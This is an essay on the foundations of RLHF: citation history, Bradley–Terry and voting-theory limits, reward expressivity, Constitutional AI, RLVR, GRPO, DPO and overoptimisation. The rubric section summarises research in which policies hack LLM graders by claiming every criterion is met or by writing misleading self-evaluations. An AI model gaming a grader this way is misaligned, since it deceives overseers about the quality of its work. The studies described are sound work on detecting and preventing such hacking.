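Christiano and colleagues knew about inverse reinforcement learning when they wrote their 2017 paper, and had a practical reason for choosing another method. They mention it in their introduction, and five of their 45 references have "inverse" in the title. They explain that it would suit tasks that people can demonstrate, but not the control of a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape.

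| Earlier work | Its purpose in the 2017 paper |
|---|---|
| Bradley and Terry (1952) | The formula for turning predicted rewards into the probability of a choice |
| Shepard (1957) and Luce (1959) | The more general rule of choice behind that formula |
| Elo (1978) | An analogy between predicted reward and a chess rating |
| Ng and Russell (2000) | A way to get a reward from demonstrations |
| Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014) | The same basic approach, tried on smaller problems |
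| Wilson and colleagues (2012) | A close model for how to ask people for comparisons |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) | A general framework that includes the 2017 method as a special case |
| Ho and Ermon (2016) | A precedent for using policy gradient methods when the reward keeps changing |

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a version of this game in which the person may only state preferences. This description places their work within inverse reinforcement learning, but doesn't mean they derived the algorithm from it.

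Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon had a more definite influence. Their paper is about imitation and doesn't have "inverse" in its title, but they developed their method from inverse reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues cite it when explaining why they focused on policy gradient methods. Pieter Abbeel is another connection. He had worked with Ng on learning from experts, and he co-wrote the paper on trust region policy optimisation, the algorithm Christiano and colleagues used to train the simulated robots. A search for the phrase "inverse reinforcement learning" would miss both connections.

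The oldest references are the strongest documentary evidence for the first view. Only four of the 45 cited works first appeared before 2000, and all four concern the formula for comparisons. The references include nothing by Bellman or Howard and no textbook by Sutton and Barto. Sutton is cited only as a co-author of a 2011 paper on training an artificial arm with human feedback.

It would be wrong to reject the second view based on these references alone. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents with an actor-critic algorithm and cited a 2016 paper for it, but the algorithm's two-part design goes back at least to a 1983 program that balanced a pole. They took the comparison formula by name from the old literature but the control methods from recent papers, so their references don't include the older work on control.

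In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) devote a section to inverse reinforcement learning, which they describe as one approach to reward modelling, with behaviour as the feedback. They cite Russell's 1998 proposal and the paper by Ng and Russell. They object to the ambiguity that Ng and Russell had faced, and to the method's assumption that people act directly on their goals even when this is a poor way to communicate them. For example, someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so instead of making it at eight for several days while a machine watches. Another section covers the cooperative version, which they describe as a formal model of reward modelling.

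Leike and colleagues also cite work older than the 2017 paper, including Wiener's 1960 essay on automation, which they cite as an informal discussion of the problem of getting machines to do what people intend. Wiener helped found the field of control by feedback, but they cite him for his warning about goals, so the citation is not evidence that RLHF got its feedback loop from him. For methods, they cite later work, including a 1992 paper on Q-learning by Watkins and Peter Dayan.

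By 2022, accounts of RLHF's origins had become shorter. Ouyang and colleagues trace it to the experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, followed by work on summaries, dialogue and translation. Their account leaves out inverse reinforcement learning, so it fits the observation by Lambert and colleagues much better than the papers of 2017 and 2018 do. Researchers seem to have left inverse reinforcement learning out of the history after they had considered it and chosen comparisons.

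### What a citation study would have to show

A systematic study would need many more papers and a way to distinguish citation chains that show influence from those that would exist anyway. If each paper cites 45 works, three steps produce more than 91,000 references, many of them to the same works. A path from an RLHF paper to Bellman or von Neumann is therefore almost certain to exist, as it is for a paper on image recognition. Such paths would be evidence that the ideas were handed down only if they were shorter or more numerous than those from comparable papers in other parts of machine learning.

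The study would also have to record what each citation was for. Two readers could independently sort the references by whether the earlier work supplied a formula or an algorithm, served as a contrast, or was only acknowledged. To establish a chain of influence, each paper in it must have taken a formula or an algorithm from the one before. Bradley and Terry's work already meets this standard for the comparison formula, because Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the model, but Wiener's essay would not meet it for the feedback loop.

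The dates of citations would help show whether developers learned from utility theory or historians connected it to the method later. In the first case, papers from the years when developers were still designing the method should cite the theory's main works. In the second, those citations should become common only after the method was famous, and mostly in surveys. The little evidence so far points to the second case for von Neumann and Morgenstern. Christiano and colleagues do not cite them in 2017, while Lambert and colleagues discuss them in 2023.

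Some borrowings would show up only in the wording. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues call a choice rule "Luce-Shephard", though their reference list correctly spells the name "Shepard". If later papers repeat the extra letter, the rule probably reached them through the 2017 paper and not directly from the psychologists. Researchers could trace arbitrary constants such as Elo's 400 in the same way.

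Rediscovery is harder to establish than inheritance, because an author who doesn't cite RankNet may still have used it. Researchers would have to check citations, colleagues, courses and shared code for a link to the older work, and they could still miss one. Early drafts and the original code might show whether the 2017 loss function was copied from a ranking method or derived from the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers could also ask several of the people who wrote it.

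## Whether comparisons justify a single reward score

Zermelo used the formula now called Bradley–Terry to rank chess players. RLHF developers do more with the scores it produces, because their algorithm averages them and subtracts a KL penalty. In the 2017 experiments, it also added up the rewards for every moment of a robot's movement.

These calculations make sense only if the differences between scores are meaningful, as they are in a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Labellers choose between two finished answers, not between gambles, so it is unclear whether their choices provide meaningful differences.

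### When a score can serve as a utility

A Bradley–Terry score can match a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility if labellers choose as in McFadden's theory, where a random error of the same typical size is added to each answer's utility and the labeller picks the answer with the higher total. The score then measures utility in units of the error. If one answer's utility is 2 units higher, labellers choose it 88% of the time, and fitting the model to their choices recovers the gap of 2.

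In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out assumptions that they say the main RLHF papers left unstated. These are that every answer has a true utility, that each labeller judges consistently but has personal biases, and that the difference between a labeller's biases towards two answers follows the same logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, for every prompt and pair.

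The last assumption is easy to violate. If labellers' errors are twice as large on technical prompts, a utility gap of 2 on those prompts leads them to prefer the better answer only 73% of the time, which gives a score gap of 1. The better answer still scores higher, but if training penalizes every change to the policy, the policy will improve its technical answers less than its other answers, even though the improvement is just as valuable.

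The order of the scores is more robust than their size. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the scores rank answers by average utility if the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. The result holds for many distributions, including the normal and the uniform.

These results assume that labellers have a utility to recover, but the way developers collect comparisons does little to test that assumption. InstructGPT's labellers ranked several answers at once, and because a ranking cannot contain a cycle, they could not violate transitivity within one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) let labellers reject both answers but not declare a tie, so labellers with no preference between two acceptable answers had to choose one anyway. Neither team asked about gambles, so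 neither tested the independence and continuity axioms. Developers could offer labellers a choice between a middling answer for certain and a coin toss between the best and worst answers, then check whether the scores predict their choices.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose labellers compare three answers and prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. If each pair is compared equally often, every answer wins as often as it loses, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even chance for every pair. Someone who remembered which answer won each comparison could predict two choices out of three, while the fitted model would be right only half the time. The model would give the same scores if labellers could not tell the answers apart.

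Individuals sometimes choose in a circle when they weigh several qualities. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of them did so. But a cycle can also come from people who are perfectly consistent:

| Labeller | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
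| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Of three labellers, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in majority voting in 1785. Each labeller could satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and a reward model trained on their combined choices would still fail to recover any one labeller's preferences.

A typical RLHF dataset can't show how common such cycles are. Sun and colleagues point out that each answer usually appears in only one comparison, whereas finding a cycle requires comparing each of three answers with the other two. They contrast this with public contests between chat assistants, which produced more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. The lack of visible cycles in a typical RLHF dataset is therefore not evidence that the labellers agree on an order.

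### A reward model as a voting rule

Even when majority preferences don't form a cycle, a single score can contradict them. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives B the highest score.

| Comparison | Labellers' choices | Fitted model's prediction |
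|---|---:|---:|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair is compared equally often, an answer with a higher total always gets a higher score. A wins 0.6 of its comparisons with B and 0.6 of those with C, for a total of 1.2. B wins 0.4 of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for a total of 1.4, while C's total is 0.4. B therefore scores higher than A, even though A wins most of their comparisons.

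This is the Borda count, a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite and one to their second choice. The average scores here are again 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training always ranks answers this way if the data covers all pairs evenly. Developers who combine their labellers' choices like this are using the Borda count, whether or not they know it.

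B scores higher than A only because the comparisons include C, which nobody ranks first. If the developers leave C out, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. The order also depends on how often each pair appears. A and B tie if they are compared with each other exactly twice as often as each is compared with C, and A comes first if they are compared more often than that. Developers usually sample the answers from a policy, so a policy that writes C less often could change whether A or B scores higher, even if the labellers' preferences stay the same.

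Arrow's theorem implies that a better voting rule would not remove every such problem. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, and asked for three things:

- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

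Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more answers can always produce a consistent ranking and also meet three conditions: an answer that everyone prefers to another must rank above it, the order of two answers must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may decide the result. A reward model always produces a consistent ranking because it gives every answer a number, so it must violate at least one of these conditions. The Borda count, which scores answers by their position in each person's ranking, violates the second. Majority voting between pairs satisfies all three but fails to produce a consistent ranking when the majority preferences form a cycle.

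Labellers can also exploit the rule. If the 60% pretend to rank the answers A, C, B, the totals become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and their favourite wins. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but users or campaigners might if they care how an assistant talks about a subject.

### What the votes leave out

B's victory is not necessarily a mistake. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of labellers rank A last. Whether B is the better answer depends on how strongly people feel, and the comparisons contain no information about that. Both sets of utilities below lead to exactly the same choices:

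| Case | Answer | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 | C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 2 | B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

In the first case the Borda count picks the answer with the highest average utility, and in the second it does not. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in general no method can recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these, however many there are. They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for students from poorer ones. If the information lowers utility by 1 for the 80% of users from richer families and raises it by 10 for the other 20%, including it raises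 average utility by 1.2, but four out of five comparisons favour leaving it out.

In 1955, John Harsanyi gave conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. As *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) states the theorem, each person and the group must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the group must be indifferent whenever everyone in it is. The theorem avoids Arrow's result because it uses the strength of people's preferences as well as their rankings.

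The theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying anyone's utilities by ten leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, so someone has to decide how much one person's satisfaction counts against another's. Pitis chose a version that allows negative weights, so that a group need not want what its only sociopath wants. He also notes that the theorem assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities. It does not cover two labellers who want the same thing for a patient but disagree about whether a medicine works.

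Harsanyi's theorem supports averaging utilities, but developers who fit one model to everyone's choices average votes instead. Ratings could help, because a model trained to minimise squared error on them learns to predict the average rating. Using that average still assumes that a 4 from one labeller means the same as a 4 from another.

Bai and colleagues had published comparisons in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effects of these mixed votes by testing reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. A model trained only on the harmlessness data did so for 3.7%, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. A model trained on both did so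 for 25.1%.

They then trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. When they compared answers by a value near the bottom of the range, an answer that was helpful by one standard and terrible by the other lost its advantage. One version of this method cut the rate to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Predicting a range did not help by itself, since the same model had a rate of 32.1% when they used its average scores. The improvement came from choosing how cautious to be when labellers' standards conflict, which developers can't do with an ordinary reward model because it gives only one score.

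### Goals that a reward cannot express

Even one perfectly consistent person's preferences can be hard to turn into rewards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms guarantee a utility for each complete course of events, but reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards given at each step, which depend only on the current state and action.

Bowling and colleagues identify the extra condition needed for a reward at each step to represent preferences. If two futures begin with the same step, that step may shrink the difference between them by a fixed discount, but it must not change which is better. Such a reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy this condition and the four original axioms.

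Giving each word its own reward and adding them up cannot capture a preference for consistent spelling. Suppose a reader accepts "colour" with "favourite" or "color" with "favorite", but dislikes either mixture. The two consistent texts contain the same four words as the two mixed texts, so their combined rewards must be equal. The consistent texts therefore cannot both score higher than both mixtures. David Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They consider tasks described as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of sequences of events, and for each type they find tasks that no reward of this kind can express.

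*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that these are counterexamples, not general conditions. It derives conditions for three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and those that depend on what is possible as well as what happens. RLHF for language models avoids the spelling problem because the reward model reads the whole answer before scoring it. The 2017 reward predictor, which scored each moment of a robot's movement, was more vulnerable to it.

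The problem arises again when an assistant works on long tasks for people who weigh the future differently. Pitis gives the example of someone who cares much less about future play than about future work. In his model, a day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value for each day of delay, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth.

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---:|
| Always play | 1.00 |
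| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day, the same calculation gives the same result, so the person plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table. Both sets of preferences are reasonable and adding them follows Harsanyi's theorem, but no reward based only on the present step can represent the sum. Pitis proves that this problem is general when discount factors may differ. He solves it by letting the reward depend on what has already happened, which takes one extra number for each objective.

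Even one person's preferences may not fit a fixed discount factor. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives the example of a walker who can follow a low, middle or high path along a cliff forever, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50. The walker can jump down but not climb back up, and also assigns plausible utilities to routes that include jumps. If a three-state model with a discount factor of 0.9 fits the utilities of the high path and those routes, it implies utilities of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, so the best path becomes the worst. A discount that varies with the state and action avoids this reversal.

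Some goals can't be expressed even by a score that covers the whole answer. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to refuse no more than 1% of requests and otherwise to be as helpful as possible. Whether one more refusal is acceptable then depends on how many other answers are refusals, which no fixed score for a single answer can reflect. Bowling and colleagues show that limits of this kind can violate both independence and continuity, and *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents several objectives that neither step-by-step rewards nor scores for whole sequences can express. In practice, a developer can penalize refusals and adjust the penalty until the refusal rate is within the limit. Ziegler and colleagues similarly used a program to adjust β to reach a target KL divergence.

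Someone might also refuse to accept any added chance of a dangerous answer, however helpful the other answers became. This violates the continuity axiom, since no mixture of outcomes would make the person indifferent. In 1953 Melvin Hausner of RAND dropped that axiom and represented preferences with a list of numbers instead of one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a similar theory for Markov decision processes. Safety could come first on such a list, with helpfulness used only to break ties. The goal would still be separate from the controller, but no single score could represent it.

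### Whether only the order matters

Many of these objections concern the size of the scores, and some researchers reply that size is unimportant. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, because the best answer stays the best under any rescaling that preserves the order. On this view, the Bradley–Terry model is one option among several. The paper's alternative trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without considering the other answer.

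They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups with six language models, two datasets and varying amounts and quality of labels. The classifiers generally did better, especially when many labels were wrong, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Both improved when the comparisons included answers to different prompts, mainly because two answers to the same prompt are often too similar for the model to learn much from comparing them.

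These experiments provide little evidence about whether people's preferences fit on a single scale. The researchers took labels from other reward models, which already gave every answer a score, and added random errors to them. The answers therefore had a true order, with no cycles and no groups of labellers with conflicting preferences. To test each reward model, the researchers had a language model write 500 answers to a prompt and kept the one with the highest score. This was practical because reinforcement learning would have required training a new policy for every setup, but it used only the order of the scores.

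The argument is correct for a single prompt and a policy free to write anything. With a KL penalty, the gaps between scores matter again, because they affect how much more often the best policy writes one answer than another. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, so developers can correct for a uniform stretch by adjusting β, but not for an uneven one.

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, compared scores learned from people's ratings with scores learned from their choices. Labellers rated the helpfulness of two answers to each prompt on a five-point scale, then marked one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers trained one reward model on the ratings and others on the choices, using the same prompts and answers. They tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known or judged to be better.

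| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---:|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices only | 91.5 |
| Choices, with stronger preferences counting more | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Adding information about how strongly people preferred an answer improved the model trained on choices by 1.2 points and nearly closed its gap with the model trained on ratings. Combining ratings and choices worked better still, perhaps because each records something the other misses. Labellers consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. But RewardBench checks only which answer scores higher, so the near tie between ratings and choices does not show that either produces the right differences in score.

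In the same dataset, filtering removed much of the disagreement before training. At least three people judged most pairs, and their agreement on direction and strength was 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart, and dropped those whose average judgement rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the samples. Agreement rose to 0.878. We can't tell from this figure whether the discarded judgements were careless or came from people with different tastes. Removing careless judgements is sensible, but if tastes differed, the remaining data fits a single score partly because the researchers removed judgements that did not fit one.

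### A game instead of a score

Other researchers accept that people's choices may not fit any score and train the policy without a fixed one. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) describe training as a game between two policies, each trained to write answers that people prefer to the other's. The solution is a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. Such a policy always exists, although it may have to vary its answers at random.

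In the cycle of A, B and C, the solution is to write each answer a third of the time. A rival that always writes A wins two-thirds of its comparisons with B, loses two-thirds of its comparisons with C and ties when both answers are A, so it wins half the time overall. This solution needs no fixed scores, and the cycle causes no contradiction.

Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy can play both sides of the game. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, and a model trained to compare answers judges every pair. Each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The algorithm still receives a single number for each answer, but that number depends on the other answers the policy currently generates.

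This changes the result for the 60% and the 40%. If the policy starts by writing A, B and C equally often, B wins the most comparisons and earns the highest reward, as it does under the Borda count. The policy then writes C less and less. Once C makes up less than a fifth of its answers, A earns more than B, and the policy settles on A. Swamy and colleagues compare ordinary reward models to a different rule, the Copeland winner, which is the answer that beats the most others. But their formula adds up the margins of victory, which amounts to the Borda count. The difference matters here because A is the Copeland winner, while B wins the Borda count.

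The game thus replaces the Borda count with something closer to majority rule, and the 40% get their least favourite answer every time. Developers who think B is the fairer compromise have no reason to switch to the game. Those who do switch are still choosing a voting rule, and Arrow's theorem implies that no such rule is neutral.

In tests on simulated control tasks, Swamy and colleagues' method learned from fewer comparisons than methods with a reward model. When the researchers combined groups whose preferences formed a cycle, their method found the mixed solution, while the method with a reward model always settled on a single behaviour. The researchers wrote the rules that generated these preferences, so the tests show that the method can handle cycles but don't show whether people labelling chat answers produce them.

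They also worry that when two equally large groups want different answers, a tiny error in a reward model can lead the policy to satisfy one group almost exclusively. The game does not prevent this if there are only two answers. Each answer wins half its comparisons with the other, so always giving one of them is as much a solution as alternating between them. A developer who wants both groups to get their preferred answer sometimes has to add that requirement.

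## Whether the parts can be replaced independently

Developers have replaced almost every part of the 2022 pipeline. Language models now do some of the labelling, programs that check answers supply some of the rewards, and newer algorithms work without a value function. One popular method trains the policy with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. But a modular part should be replaceable without redesigning the others, and developers often had to change something else at the same time.

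### A language model in place of the labeller

Researchers at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to judge harmful answers. In *Constitutional AI*, they replaced those judgements with a short list of written principles, the constitution. They began with a model that RLHF had already made helpful. It answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using one of the principles, and revised the answer. The researchers trained the model to imitate the revisions. The resulting model then wrote two answers to each request, and a language model used a principle to judge which was better. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgements and people's choices about helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as before.

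A language model can output a probability where a person would make a choice. If it outputs an 80% probability that the warm answer is better, the loss can count this as 0.8 of a choice for the warm answer and 0.2 of a choice for the blunt one, much as the 2017 loss counted a tie as half a choice for each. The best-fitting gap between the scores is then 1.39, because 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and e^1.39 is about 4.

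So the new labeller fitted the old interface, and one of the researchers' aims was to change the objective without collecting new human labels. But they write that their method only "partially replaces" RLHF, since it still used people's choices about helpfulness. They also added the revision stage, which gave reinforcement learning a starting policy that already handled harmful requests roughly as intended.

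A new labeller may also prefer different outputs. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had people and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, compare summaries from two models. People preferred the first model's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important information better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise, so the added phrase changed which model won.

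Checking GPT-4's agreement with individual people would not have revealed its bias towards longer, more repetitive summaries. It agreed with them 70% of the time on the first version of the question and 67% on the second, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. People's independent mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but GPT-4's bias favours the same kind of answer every time, and a reward model trained on its choices would learn that bias too.

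### Rewards from checks and written criteria

A program can check some answers without human judgment. If a prompt asks for the solution to an equation, the program compares the policy's final answer with the known one and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, it can run tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert's textbook credits Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, with introducing RLVR to general assistants. It credits DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with scaling RLVR up to train reasoning.

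The reinforcement learning algorithm can stay the same, since it still receives one number for each answer. But the check replaces the labellers, the comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula as well as the reward model. This puts developers back in the position of the researchers who worked on backgammon, where the rules decide who has won.

The starting policy has to suit the new reward. A reward model can score one bad answer above another, so even a poor policy gets some guidance, whereas a simple check gives every wrong answer the same 0. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, recommends training a weak model by imitation first, because a model that never reaches a correct answer never gets a reward. If a policy writes 16 answers to each problem and is right 30% of the time, it will produce at least one correct answer on 99.7% of the problems.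 If it is right only once in a thousand attempts, it will produce no correct answer on about 98% of them and learn nothing from those problems.

No program can check whether a reply to the panicking presenter is kind. For tasks like this, developers can write down criteria and use a language model as the grader. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the grader reads an answer once and marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

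r = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where s is the mark for a criterion and w is its weight. Suppose the rubric, or list of criteria, gives three points for practical advice, two for acknowledging the stress and one for using fewer than 40 words. The warm answer runs to 48 words, so it earns 5/6, or 0.83. The blunt answer gives advice and is short, so it earns 4/6, or 0.67.

Nobody compares answers to produce these scores. The developer decides that acknowledging stress is worth two-thirds as much as giving advice. A reward model would have had to infer that weighting from labellers' choices. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the approach to Constitutional AI, which applied the same principles to every task, whereas developers can now write a rubric for each prompt.

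A grader's weaknesses directly affect what the policy learns. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the grader's biases and random noise. If the grader tends to accept an answer's claim to meet every criterion, the policy can earn more by making that claim. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier study in which policies wrote long evaluations of their own answers that misled the grader. The researchers proposed extra criteria against such tricks. Although a rubric is easy to edit, this one needed editing because of what the policy had learned to do.

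Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some of the criteria at each step, so the list the policy trains on keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before reinforcement learning begins.

### An optimiser without a value function

The usual algorithm for RLHF, PPO, uses a value function to judge whether an answer turned out better than expected. Group-relative methods use the average score of several answers to the same prompt instead. The best known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024. It gives each answer an advantage, which determines how much training raises or lowers the answer's probability:

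A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the presenter, and they score 1.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Subtracting the mean, 0.7, from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives advantages of 1.40, 0.47, −0.70 and −1.16.

RLHF inherited its critic, the value function, from the 1983 pole-balancer, as the second view holds. Developers can still leave it out because it is of little use in this kind of training. Lambert and Calandra point out in *The Alignment Ceiling* that the policy takes no further action once it has answered a prompt.

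Changing the optimiser also changes what the scores mean. If the policy writes two answers, GRPO gives them advantages of 1 and −1 whether they score 1.3 and 0.2 or 1.3 and 1.2. PPO would normally react far more strongly to the first pair of scores. A developer who switches to GRPO can keep the reward model but loses some of the information in its scores.

The optimiser comes closest to being modular. Lambert's textbook covers REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO and several other policy gradient algorithms that can all train a policy on the same kind of reward. A developer who swaps one for another will probably have to adjust the new algorithm's settings, but doesn't need to collect new comparisons or train a new reward model.

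### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation (DPO) from the equations of the existing pipeline. DPO removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning algorithm together.

The derivation starts from the best policy under a KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers to the prompt, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, we can rewrite the average reward minus the penalty, for any policy π, as

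β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no other policy can do better.

This formula is hard to use directly because nobody can calculate Z(x) for a language model. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10¹⁴¹ possible answers of 30 tokens. Reinforcement learning gets around the problem by sampling answers and improving the policy gradually. Rafailov and colleagues instead took the logarithm of both sides and solved for the reward:

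r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain β log Z(x), so it cancels:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β log [ π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ] − β log [ π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] )

The chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another now depends only on two policies. The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of π* and adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

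loss = −log σ( β log [ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − β log [ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] )

Suppose the only possible answers are the warm one, with a reward of 1.3, and the blunt one, with a reward of 0.2. If the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 and β is 1, then Z is 2.45 and the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Computing β log(π*/π_ref) from these probabilities gives 0.41 for the warm answer and −0.69 for the blunt one. Both are 0.89 below the original rewards because the formula leaves out β log Z, but the difference between them is still 1.1.

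There is no longer a separate reward network, though Rafailov and colleagues describe the policy as containing an implicit reward model. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model can be represented in this implicit form, apart from an amount that is the same for every answer to a prompt.

For the same reason, the loss keeps the reward model's assumptions. It still assumes that a single score explains every choice, which no score can do when preferences form a cycle. The KL penalty also remains, through β and the reference model.

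DPO merges reward modeling and policy training into one step, which removes some options. A team with a separate reward model can use it to train several policies, or try several values of β, without returning to the comparisons, but a team using DPO needs the comparisons for every run. It also can't use scores from a check or a rubric directly. The DPO loss takes choices between answers, so the team would first have to turn the scores into pairs.

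DPO also has no direct control over answers that nobody compared. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers each start with a probability of 1%. If training lowers the chosen answer to 0.8% and the rejected one to 0.2%, the loss falls even though both answers have become less likely. The 1% they lost has gone to other answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm would sample some of those answers and get scores for them.

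In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO worked at least as well as PPO. Judged by GPT-4, the DPO model's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the PPO model. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. But in *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) got a higher average score from their best PPO model than from a DPO model trained on the same preference data. They picked that PPO model from several settings and stages of training, so the result doesn't show that PPO usually does better.

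### True scores that fall as learned scores rise

Stiennon and colleagues had found that too much optimisation made summaries worse, but measuring this in detail would have taken far too many human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

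They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, without any training. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the learned score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores follow

best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

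reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results, with different values for each method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it predicted the scores well.

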